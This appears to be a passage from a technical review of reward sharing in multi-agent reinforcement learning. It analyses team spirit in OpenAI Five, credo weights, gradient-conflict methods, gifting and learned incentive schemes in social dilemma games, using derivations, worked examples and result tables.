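The most likely reason is that the agents differed in what they had already learned. Willis and colleagues' agents had learned to harvest sustainably alone and in small groups before larger groups made them greedy. SocialJax agents had to learn restraint from scratch, which is hard because most of its benefit comes later and goes to others. More sharing makes that benefit easier to notice, so these agents may need a higher ratio to learn restraint than to prefer it once they had learned it. Guo and colleagues leave a formal estimate of s* in their games to future work, and their ratios shouldn't be read as estimates of it.

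Other differences may matter too. Willis and colleagues used 2,000-step episodes, networks with memory, and different maps. They also gave each agent its own network, but this probably isn't the main cause, since separate networks made almost no difference in SocialJax. Starting SocialJax agents from a lone harvester's policy would directly test whether the starting policy matters.

### Why a middle angle isn't a middle share

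In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used social value orientation to train populations of 30 agents on Clean Up and a harvesting game. Populations with a target angle of 45°, halfway between selfish and altruistic, earned almost nothing, as did selfish ones. This result might seem to count against partial sharing. SocialJax agents with the same angle earned only 51 in Clean Up, far less than at 90°.

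But the target at 45° is for an agent to earn as much as its co-players do on average, not to give their rewards half the weight. If seven agents strip every patch and end up equally poor, they meet this target. The result therefore shows that a preference for equal rewards can fail to produce cooperation, but partial sharing could still work well.

### Sharing within subgroups

Agents can also share all their reward with a few co-players and none with the rest. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided a population into teams of equal size and trained each agent on its team's mean reward.

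Their first test used 30 agents that repeatedly played the donation game with random partners. Suppose an agent has a probability ν of meeting a member of its own subgroup. Radke and colleagues assume that two members split their joint payoff equally, so cooperating with a fellow member gains the agent (b − c)/2. Cooperating with an outsider costs it c. It therefore does at least as well by cooperating when:

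ν(b − c)/2 − (1 − ν)c ≥ 0

Multiplying by 2 and collecting the terms in ν gives:

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, at least a third of an agent's partners must come from its own subgroup. With b = 2, the requirement rises to two thirds.

In training, however, agents received the average over the whole subgroup, not over the pair. In a subgroup of m agents, cooperating with a fellow member adds (b − c)/m to the agent's reward, and cooperating with an outsider subtracts c/m. The m cancels out, which leaves a weaker requirement:

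ν ≥ c/b

For b = 5, this is 0.2 instead of 0.33. Radke and colleagues count 13 of their 18 combinations of subgroup size and benefit as favouring defection. With the weaker requirement, 9 do.

Both formulas also assume that an agent chooses before it knows whom it has met, but in the experiments agents could see which subgroup their partner belonged to. An agent with this information should cooperate with every fellow member and defect against every outsider. With b = 2, agents in five subgroups of six learned to do this. With b = 5, they cooperated with outsiders as well. For b = 5 and b = 10, agents earned about as much under every division into subgroups as under full sharing.

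Why the agents cooperated with outsiders is unclear. In a later paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that rewards within a subgroup vary less and that meetings between members provide strong positive feedback. The agents may also have failed to learn to treat outsiders differently, even though doing so would have raised their reward. In a subgroup of six, defecting against an outsider raises an agent's reward by only 1/6, while one partner's choice toward any member can change it by 5/6. If so, longer or more precise training might end this cooperation.

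### Weighting self, subgroup and everyone

The later paper, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, combines three rewards. An agent's credo is a set of weights that add up to 1:

training reward = ψ × own reward + φ × subgroup mean + ω × everyone's mean

For the donation game, the paper derives the following condition for cooperation:

φ(ν − 2c/(b + c)) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

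This contains an algebraic mistake. In the last steps, Radke and colleagues divide the subgroup term by (b + c)/2 but leave the other terms unchanged. The correct version, under the same assumptions, is:

φ(ν(b + c)/2 − c) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

The mistake is harmless when only φ is above zero, but it can reverse the prediction for a mixture. With b = 5, c = 1, ν = 0.5, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.2, the published left side is 0.13, which is below the right side of 0.2 and so predicts defection. The correct left side is 0.4, which predicts cooperation.

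Even the corrected condition splits payoffs within the pair, whereas the training reward averages them over subgroups of 5 and a population of 25, a mismatch that can be avoided by converting the weights into sharing ratios. An agent with ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8 puts a weight of 0.232 on its own reward and 0.032 on each co-player's, so w, the ratio of the second to the first, is only 0.14. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation requires w above 0.2. If the agent puts the 0.8 on its subgroup instead, w toward fellow members is 0.44. This fits the finding that, with c = 1 and some weight on self, agents cooperated more when most of the remaining weight was on the subgroup than when most of it was on everyone.

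Radke and colleagues then trained six PPO agents, in three pairs, on Clean Up. They tested 21 combinations of weights with eight runs each. The table shows four of them, with the division of labour in a typical run:

| Weights (self, pair, everyone) | Share of own reward kept | Mean reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 230 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 306 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
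| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 299 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 250 | Fewer than 2 full-time cleaners |

Agents that put a little weight on their own reward and the rest on everyone's earned 33% more than agents with full sharing. Their credo is equivalent to reward exchange at w = 0.4, close to the 0.5 that the other two studies found for Clean Up. The agreement is only approximate because Radke and colleagues tested no ratio between 0.4 and 1 without a subgroup term.

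Sharing mainly within pairs worked almost as well, and each agent kept much more of its own reward. In a typical run, two of the three pairs had one member clean while the other picked apples, and both members of the third pair picked apples and relied on the others' cleaning. If each of the four pickers collects about 600 apples, with weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 a cleaner receives 240, its partner 360, and each member of the third pair 600. The earlier paper also found that six agents earned more in three pairs or two groups of three than with full sharing, but that the pairs divided their reward less equally than the groups of three.

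The runs that Radke and colleagues describe seem better than average. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give a mean reward of 400 per agent, not 306 or 299. The division of labour they illustrate was the most common, but other runs must have done considerably worse.

### Why the best share can lie in the middle

Partial sharing sometimes beats full sharing, and incentives alone can't explain why. Agents that share reward fully could play the same policies as agents that share less, and they would all prefer the higher total reward, so something must keep them from learning those policies.

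An individual reward can evidently help agents learn even when there is no social dilemma. *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) considers agents that perform a shared task but have their own preferences about how to do it. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of the task reward and its preference. Durugkar and colleagues prove that such agents can reach an equilibrium with the best possible task reward even if their preferences don't fully match the task. In their experiments, as Radke and colleagues summarise them, a group performed best when its agents had some selfish preferences.

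Willis, Guo, Radke and their colleagues all suggest that partial sharing makes credit assignment clearer. In the simple noise model, seven agents need far fewer samples to learn a private skill at w = 0.5 than under a team reward. This explanation also fits the differences between games. In Clean Up, agents must learn to pick apples well, which benefits the picker directly. In Commons Harvest and Gift Refinement, agents mainly need to learn restraint or generosity, and more sharing makes that easier. In Coins, where each agent has only one co-player to add noise, returns were almost the same from w = 0.5 to w = 1.

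But none of these studies measured the noise. A better test would keep the full team reward as the goal but give each agent a less noisy difference reward. If partial sharing then lost its advantage in Clean Up, unclear credit was probably the cause.

Partial sharing may also help agents explore better. Radke and colleagues argue that under full sharing, cleaners receive so much reward from the pickers that they never learn to pick apples themselves. At w = 0.4, an apple that one of six agents picks adds 1/3 to its reward instead of 1/6, so a cleaner that enters the orchard is more likely to notice the benefit of picking. This explanation is hard to separate from clearer credit, because both depend on how much an agent's own apples stand out in its reward.

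Prior skill seems to make this less important. When w rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in Clean Up, the return fell by 26% for SocialJax agents, which learned from scratch, but by only 7% for Willis and colleagues' agents, which already knew how to clean and pick. Both drops are small relative to the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence.

Agents in Radke and colleagues' experiment divided labour better under partial sharing, but this doesn't explain why they failed to find that division under full sharing. If two cleaners can supply four pickers, then in a group with four cleaners and two pickers, a surplus cleaner that switched to picking would raise everyone's reward. That split is therefore not an equilibrium, even under a full team reward.

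Partial sharing gives surplus cleaners an added incentive to switch to picking, because pickers receive more reward than cleaners. With 600 apples per picker and w = 0.4, a picker receives 440 and a cleaner 320. The cleaner still receives more than the 230 it would get under full sharing. Agents in SocialJax cleaned about as many river tiles with partial sharing as with full sharing, but this doesn't necessarily mean there were no surplus cleaners. Agents can't clean more pollution than appears, so two agents may clean as many tiles as four.

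If the main problem was too many cleaners, partial sharing worked partly because it favours picking, and the agents happened to be picking too little. In a group that cleaned too little, favouring picking would lower the return.

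## Changing the balance between own and team reward during training

The amount of reward sharing that helps an agent learn early in training may be too small to make it cooperate once it is skilled. Individual reward contains little noise from co-players, so agents can learn basic skills from it quickly, but they then pursue only their own return. A team reward gives them the right objective but makes those skills slower to learn. A designer might therefore have agents share little of their reward at first and more later.

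### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which in April 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero that collects gold, fights, and helps to destroy the other team's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained the system with PPO. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's mean is mean(ρ), the hero learns from:

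rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · mean(ρ)

They call τ the team spirit. A hero's own reward also counts toward the mean, so the hero keeps more than 1 − τ of it. For n agents, the retained share and the sharing ratio are:

s = 1 − τ + τ/n and w = τ / (n − (n − 1)τ)

| Team spirit τ | Retained share s (five agents) | Sharing ratio w (five agents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.17 (1/6) |
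| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

At τ = 0.5, a hero still values its own reward six times as much as a teammate's.

Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over OpenAI Five's ten months of training. They later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. They kept τ at 0.3 for the first 13 days, then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five first, and it went on to win more than 98% of their games. So agents could reach this level without a full team reward, although Rerun also had the advantage of training on the final game throughout.

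"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" aimed for τ = 1, where every hero receives the team's average reward, because only the team's success matters in the end. OpenAI started training with a lower τ because it found that this reduced the variance of the policy gradient early on and gave each hero a clearer reward for learning to fight.

To check this, they trained separate systems with different constant values of τ. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach ratings up to about 125, but agents with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175.

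The best value of τ therefore rose with skill, as one would expect if noise matters most to beginners. But these runs covered only early training, whereas Rerun had already reached a rating of 210 when τ began to rise. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a hypothesis that τ = 1 is best later on. The experiment also compared only constant values, so it doesn't show how much agents gain from raising τ during training.

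Teammates in Dota 2 win or lose together, and every hero in OpenAI Five receives the full reward of 5 for a win, whatever the value of τ. Team spirit only spreads the rewards that individual heroes earn during the game, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold. OpenAI Five is therefore evidence that less sharing can help agents learn, but it doesn't show that more sharing can resolve a social dilemma.

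These smaller rewards can create a conflict that the game doesn't have, because two heroes may compete for the same gold. At first, Rerun's agents discounted future rewards so heavily that a win 10 minutes away was worth only 5 × e^(−600/180) ≈ 0.18, as much as 30 units of gold at the start of a game. Raising τ removes the conflict over gold. As OpenAI Five trained, it began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, which would be hard to learn if each hero were rewarded mainly for its own gold. Berner and colleagues don't attribute the change to team spirit, though.

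### Starting with individual reward in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, a period of individual reward can also teach agents to defect. In the three-agent cleaning game, agents learn to clean under full team reward (τ = 1) only if they already clean more than about 24% of the time. If they first trained on individual reward for long enough, they would fall below that level, and switching to full team reward would not make them start cleaning again.

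Willis and colleagues estimate s* using a curriculum that begins with a single agent. This agent has no one to exploit, and its individual reward is also the team reward, so it can learn to harvest or clean without noise from others and without learning to defect. Willis and colleagues then add players one at a time. In Clean Up, they also scale the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players so that the incentives stay similar.

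Once there are seven players, s is lowered in stages to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it adapts to something new.

The selfish period in the middle of this curriculum is meant to make the test hard, so a designer who only wants cooperative agents can skip it. Willis and colleagues trained groups at a fixed share without this period. Those groups started from a lone agent's policy and could cooperate with slightly less sharing than the staged runs needed.

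The staged runs were also long, with 162 million steps for the nine changes of s alone. Because the two kinds of run had different starting points, they don't show whether lowering s in stages leads to a higher return than fixing it at s* from the start. For a social dilemma, it seems safer to teach agents skills individually and have them share enough reward as soon as they meet.

### What can go wrong when the reward changes

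A critic that has learned to predict returns under one reward will be wrong under another. Suppose a hero's own expected return is 300 and the team's mean is 100. The hero's expected training return is then 240 at τ = 0.3 but only 140 at τ = 0.8. If τ jumps from 0.3 to 0.8, the critic will keep predicting 240 until it relearns, and its errors may distort the policy's updates in the meantime.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which studies a two-stage reward for robots, raises the same concern and compares sudden changes with gradual ones. It also suggests that a sudden change might be safe if the old reward is part of the new one, because both should then push the policy in partly the same direction. An agent's own reward is also part of the team reward, but in a social dilemma the two push in opposite directions when the agent chooses between cooperating and defecting. The argument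 is therefore weakest for the choices that matter most.

Berner and colleagues introduced many changes to the game gradually, raising the share of training games that included each change from none to all. If the agents' rating fell, the researchers went back and tried again more slowly. A designer could raise τ in the same way. Training can still become unstable with gradual changes, as it did in one of Willis and colleagues' five Clean Up runs when s was very low.

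The order of changes can matter too. Rerun's agents got worse when they started using Divine Rapier, a valuable item that a hero drops when it dies and that anyone can pick up, but OpenAI Five did not. Berner and colleagues suggest that this was because they had added the item to OpenAI Five only after raising τ to 1, and that the item makes rewards more variable when it changes hands. If so, sharing *reduced* noise in this case, because when one teammate picks up what another has dropped, their individual rewards change but the team's total may not.

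### Agents that adjust their own weights

A schedule that suits one game or one kind of agent may not suit another. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports that a team reward did not hurt independent learners in a Space Invaders test, although each algorithm was run only once with each reward. Since the noise in the team reward did so little harm there, starting with individual reward would not help. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one type of simulated aircraft did better in training with a shared reward and another did worse.

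Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, let each agent choose its own credo, the weights ψ, φ and ω that it puts on its own reward, its subgroup's and everyone's. Agent i learns from:

ψᵢRᵢ + (φᵢ / Σφⱼ) · ΣφⱼRⱼ + (ωᵢ / Σωⱼ) · ΣωⱼRⱼ

The sums with φ run over the agent's subgroup, and the sums with ω run over the whole population. Each agent puts part of its reward into two pools and receives a share of each pool in proportion to its own weight, so the total reward stays the same.

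Every agent has two learners. PPO chooses its actions in the game, and every 96 episodes a Q-learner may move 0.2 from one of the three weights to another. The Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(c, m) of how good it is to make move m when the credo is c. After seeing the agent's average reward R̄ under the new credo c′, it updates this estimate in the standard way:

Q(c, m) ← Q(c, m) + α(R̄ + γ · max Q(c′, ·) − Q(c, m))

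It makes a random move 20% of the time.

Radke and Tilbury tested six agents in Clean Up, divided into three pairs. The agents started at full sharing, which Radke and Tilbury already knew was worse than some mixtures, so the weights had to move in the opposite direction from OpenAI Five's. Over four runs, self-tuning agents averaged 320 each, compared with 264 for agents that kept full sharing. Agents that shared everything within fixed pairs earned more than either. In one self-tuning run, one of three cleaners became a picker halfway through, leaving the more efficient division of two cleaners and four pickers.

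Radke and Tilbury call these results preliminary. When agents start from full sharing, any change of credo gives more weight to an agent's own reward or its pair's, so random changes might have helped too. Agents with randomly changing credos would be a useful control.

Letting agents choose their own weights can also bring the social dilemma back. Suppose three pickers earn 500 each, three cleaners earn nothing, and all six share fully, so each receives 250. If one picker moves 0.2 of its weight to its own reward, it receives 0.2 × 500 + (0.8/5.8) × 1,400 ≈ 293. A cleaner that did the same would receive only 207. A picker therefore gains by sharing less as long as the cleaners keep cleaning, but if all the pickers stop sharing, the cleaners have little reason to continue. This didn't happen in the four runs. Radke and Tilbury plan a harder test with agents that start out selfish.

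Many systems still use a fixed mixture. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), language models in a team learn from a local reward for their own role plus α times a team reward. For a pair that writes and tests code, the team reward is the fraction of trusted tests that the program passes.

### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Another approach keeps the two rewards separate and adjusts how the agent learns from them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) trains agents to maximise both at once. On a task where a team escorts and protects someone, this gave better and more stable results than a direct adaptation of MADDPG, a standard actor-critic method.

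Later methods compare the directions of two policy gradients: g_ind, the gradient of an agent's own expected return, and g_col, the gradient of the group's mean return. Training on a fixed mixture of rewards follows (1 − τ)g_ind + τg_col at every step, whether or not the two gradients conflict. They conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning that a small step along either gradient lowers the return that the other increases.

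PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. For g_ind, the result is:

g̃_ind = g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col

It does the same for g_col and follows the average of the two results. For example, if g_ind = (1, 0) and g_col = (−1, 2), then g̃_ind = (0.8, 0.4) and g̃_col = (0, 2). A small step along g̃_ind raises the agent's own return and barely changes the group's, while a small step along g̃_col raises the group's return and barely changes the agent's.

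FCGrad, which Kim and Sycara (2025) introduce in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, uses these projections to make returns more equal:

- If the gradients don't conflict, the agent follows (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col.
- If they conflict and the agent's own return is no higher than the group's mean, it follows g̃_ind.
- If they conflict and its own return is above the mean, it follows g̃_col.

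Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither the agent's own return nor the group's mean. But this doesn't protect co-players. If an agent's update gains it 2 and costs a co-player 1, both returns that the agent considers go up. The guarantee also allows an agent to make no progress at all. In the donation game, suppose a policy consists of one number, the probability of cooperating. Then g_ind = −1 and g_col = 1, both projections are zero, and the agents stay wherever they started. With a fixed mixture and τ above 0.5, they would learn to cooperate. (A neural network has many weights, so its gradients rarely cancel completely.)

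An earlier method, AgA, moves agents toward stable points of the collective objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, write it for losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, so the agents step against this vector:

g_col + λ(g_ind + H g_col)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. Stepping against H g_col moves the agents toward a point where the collective gradient is zero. That point may be unstable, so AgA chooses the sign of λ at each step to approach stable points and avoid unstable ones. But when λ is negative, the update also works against the agent's own gradient.

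In a two-player example, Li and colleagues found that players who followed their own gradients did not reach the highest total reward. Players who followed the collective gradient did, but player 1's reward rose and fell along the way. Players using AgA also reached it, and player 1's reward stayed high. Li and colleagues report that AgA did better than comparable methods in larger games too, including Clean Up and Harvest with five agents.

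Kim and Sycara compared these methods in modified SocialJax games, with four runs each. They gave the four agents in Clean Up and Harvest unequal starting positions, and made green coins 15 times as common as red ones in Coins. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' individual returns, which is 0 when all earn the same:

| What the agents follow | Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
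| Individual gradient | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Collective gradient | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| PCGrad | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| AgA | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| FCGrad | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

In Clean Up, FCGrad roughly matched the mean return of the collective gradient, and its worst-off agent earned more than under any other method. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest mean return and the highest return for the worst-off agent. AgA did not learn well in Clean Up, although Li and colleagues had found that it did, perhaps because the two teams used different versions of the game and different implementations. In Coins and Clean Up, the fixed mixture achieved most of FCGrad's gain in equality over the collective gradient, so handling conflicts separately added relatively little in those two games.

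Equalising the players' returns can reduce their total. Suppose the players in Coins collect 15 green coins and one red coin. If each takes only its own colour, the green player earns 15 and the red player 1. To equalise their returns, the red player would have to take an average of 3.5 green coins. For each one, it would gain 1 and the green player would lose 3, made up of the missed reward of 1 and a penalty of 2. Both would then earn 4.5, but the total would fall from 16 to 9, so a designer who cares only about collective return would not want to equalise them.

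FCGrad also requires choosing a weight, β. Kim and Sycara set it to 0.5 in Coins, 0.7 in Clean Up and 0.8 in Harvest. In a fixed mixture, these values correspond to sharing ratios of 0.33, 0.37 and 0.5.

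## Agents that learn to reward one another

Under reward exchange, an agent passes on the same share of its reward however its co-players behave. An agent can also make the transfer depend on what a co-player does. In the donation game, suppose player 1 defects but gives player 2 a reward of 1.5 whenever player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Player 1 keeps 1.5 of the 3 it receives. Both do better than under mutual defection, and because the transfer comes out of player 1's own reward, the total stays at 2.

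If agents can learn when to transfer reward to one another, a designer doesn't have to set these transfers. But learning to give is hard, and several methods make it easier by letting agents give out extra reward that isn't taken from what any agent has earned.

### Giving as an extra action

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a "give" action to the commons game of Perolat and colleagues. Ten agents harvested apples in 1,000-step episodes. Besides the beam that removes a co-player for a while, each had a second beam with the same range, which divided a gift of 1 equally among the agents it reached. Lupu and Precup tried three ways of funding the gifts:

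- With zero-sum gifts, the giver loses 1 and the recipients together gain 1.
- With a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with 40 units that it can only give away.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent gets one more unit to give away for every two apples it eats.

Gifts from either budget don't reduce the giver's own reward, so they increase the total reward. Ten agents with fixed budgets can together add as much as 400 per episode.

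Agents that couldn't give went through the usual collapse, stripping the map from about episode 1,500 to 3,500. Agents with budgets did the same. Agents with zero-sum gifts had only a small dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Generosity probably explains only part of this. Agents explore by acting at random, so they sometimes give by accident, and under the zero-sum rule they lose 1 reward if anybody is in range. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to avoid this loss by removing agents in front of them. They had therefore learned to aim before apples became scarce, and the patches survived because fewer agents were harvesting. For most of the period in which the other groups collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents that could not give, yet kept more co-players out of play.

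Lupu and Precup also tested the agents with both beams switched off, to see how greedy they were. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, agents trained with zero-sum gifts harvested more sustainably than the others, perhaps because gifts had encouraged restraint, but by the end of training every group stripped the map in this test.

Agents in all the groups eventually stopped giving, except for some with empty budgets that used the giving action to wait. The agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't repay a generous co-player or refuse a greedy one.

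### Why selfish learners stop giving

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that zero-sum giving never pays in a game played once. If agent i earns uᵢ in the game and gives away gᵢ, and its co-players' gifts are gⱼ, it ends up with:

uᵢ − gᵢ + Σgⱼ / (n − 1)

Agent i's gift gᵢ only lowers its own payoff, so whatever the others do, it would have been better off by gᵢ if it had given nothing.

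A gift can therefore benefit the giver only by changing what the recipient does later, and an ordinary learner easily misses this. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, point out that reinforcement learning maximises the return within one episode, whereas a recipient changes its behaviour only after updating its policy, usually over many episodes. In the donation game, player 1 loses its 1.5 immediately, but the extra cooperation comes in later episodes, and the algorithm credits it to whatever player 1 is doing by then.

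Gifts can still affect what agents learn, even if the agents later stop giving them. Wang and colleagues tested a Stag Hunt in which two agents that hunt together get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −6. Without gifts, agents learned to hunt together in 8.6% of 1,024 runs. When they could give each other 10, they did so in 21.4%. The effect depended on the risk of hunting alone. With a lone-hunter payoff of −10, the rate rose from 0% to 19.0% when gifts were allowed, but with a payoff of −2 it fell from 25.4% to 22.0%. The rate also rose less in larger groups, from 5.1% to 7.4% with four players.

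Wang and colleagues argue that gifts make hunting less risky. This seems doubtful for a game played once, because the partner chooses its gift without knowing whether the recipient will hunt, so the gift raises the recipient's expected payoff equally whether it hunts or forages. Perhaps giving away reward just disturbs early learning, which would help where nearly every run otherwise ends in foraging. Zero-sum gifts couldn't resolve a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, because mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium.

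### Looking ahead to the recipient's next update

The method of Yang and colleagues, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), makes the giver account for how its payments change the recipient's policy. Besides its policy, each agent i has an incentive function, a second neural network with weights ηᵢ. This network takes in the agent's observation and its co-players' actions, and sets a payment pᵢⱼ to each co-player j, between 0 and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

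1. The agents play an episode. At each step, agent j's training reward is its individual reward plus the payments it receives, rⱼ + Σpᵢⱼ.
2. Agent j updates its policy weights θⱼ with an ordinary policy gradient. Here β is the size of the update and Gⱼₜ is agent j's return from step t onward, including payments:

   θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ Gⱼₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼₜ | oⱼₜ)

3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
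4. Agent i adjusts ηᵢ to increase its own return R̂ᵢ from the second episode, minus α times what it paid out in the first. R̂ᵢ leaves out any payments that agent i received.

For the last step, the agent needs to know how its payments affected its later return. It gets this from the chain rule:

∇R̂ᵢ(ηᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ (∂R̂ᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

The first factor measures how a change in agent i's payments would have changed agent j's new policy. The second measures how agent j's new policy affects agent i's return.

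The donation game gives a small example. Player 2 cooperates with probability p, and player 1 pays it x for cooperating and y for defecting. Cooperating then changes player 2's reward by x − y − 1. With β = 0.1 and an exact gradient, player 2 updates to:

p̂ = p + 0.1(x − y − 1)

Player 1 earns 3 whenever player 2 cooperates, so each unit added to x raises its expected reward after the update by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and each unit added to y lowers it by 0.3. Suppose that payments cost player 1 nothing and that it changes them by these amounts each time, without going below zero:

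| Round | Payment for cooperating, x | Payment for defecting, y | p after player 2's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.41 |

Player 2 becomes more cooperative once the difference between the payments exceeds 1, which is what cooperation costs it.

The result changes if the rewards player 1 gives are fully subtracted from its own return (α = 1). With p = 0.5, raising x by 1 then loses it 0.5 on average and gains it only 0.3, so it lowers x. This calculation leaves out the fact that player 2 would have kept cooperating in later rounds, because LIO accounts for only one update ahead. Yang and colleagues found that the subtracted amount, called the cost term, can push the rewards given to zero before either agent has learned what effect they have. So they used an α of 0.0001 in Clean Up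 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a third game, Escape Room, they set α to 1 but trained the cost term separately, at a tenth of the learning rate.

### What LIO achieved

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though the proof leaves out the penalty for giving rewards. In 20 training runs on a version where the pair receives −2 per round for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection, two LIO agents came close to −2.

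When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent defected and gave its partner incentives to cooperate, and their total reward settled near −3. The partner gets −3 per round before incentives. An incentive slightly above 1 is enough to make cooperating worthwhile and would leave the partner at about −2, the same as under mutual defection. Almost all of the gain can therefore go to the agent that gives the incentive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard against agents using incentives to exploit others.

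In Escape Room, an agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each of those agents receives −1. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best collective return is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents and two needed at the lever, it is 8. LIO agents came close to both figures over 20 runs, and also reached the best outcome with five agents, three of them at the lever. Selfish learners got negative returns. Learners with an ordinary "give" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

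The Clean Up experiments used only two agents, on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 cells, with 50-step episodes and five runs. Each agent could see the whole map. One LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as two agents trained by one central learner on their joint reward. Ordinary actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

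Yang and colleagues tested which actions the picker rewarded by pairing it with scripted partners. For much of training, it rewarded shots that removed pollution more than shots that missed. Later it rewarded misses as well, possibly because its real partner had stopped missing and the picker had lost the ability to distinguish them.

LIO needs a lot of information about co-players. In its basic form, an agent has access to their policy weights and updates. In a decentralised version, the agent estimates a co-player's policy from its actions, but must still know the co-player's observations and individual rewards, and know that the co-player learns by reinforcement learning. This version also solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly. In both versions, recipients can't refuse the rewards other agents give them.

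### Payments that grow and shrink with the rewards

LIO limits the reward one agent can give another, and this limit is fixed before training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit was 3, more than enough to offset the gain of 1 from defecting. If all the game's rewards were ten times larger, the agents would face the same dilemma, but the gain from defecting would be 10 and a limit of 3 would be too low to offset it.

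Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show that an earlier method, MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), has a similar weakness. MATE agents exchange tokens worth a fixed reward x. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does only if:

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

With the usual payoffs of R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, the token has to be worth at least 1, which is its standard value. Doubling all the payoffs doubles this minimum.

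Their own method, DRIVE, has no fixed payment. At each step, the agents exchange messages:

1. Agent i compares the step's result with what its critic predicted. If the result is at least as good, it sends its reward rᵢ to each neighbour, meaning each co-player within reach.
2. Each neighbour j subtracts rᵢ from its own average reward so far, r̄ⱼ, and replies with the difference, dᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ − rᵢ.
3. Agent i adds the lowest reply it received to its reward and subtracts the lowest reply it sent:

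   r′ᵢ = rᵢ + minⱼ dᵢⱼ − minⱼ dⱼᵢ

If an agent sent or received no messages, the corresponding term is zero. When an agent does much better than a neighbour usually does, it therefore loses reward and the neighbour gains that reward.

Suppose player 1 in the donation game always defects against a partner that always cooperates. Player 1 sends 3, and player 2, whose average is −1, replies with −4. Player 1 ends up with 3 − 4 = −1 and player 2 with −1 + 4 = 3, so they have swapped rewards. If both cooperate or both defect, their rewards don't change:

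| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 3 |
| **Defect** | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 3 in either case. Reward exchange would give the same payoffs with a retained share of 0, where each player learns only from the other's reward. DRIVE therefore shares more than a team reward does, and far more than the donation game requires.

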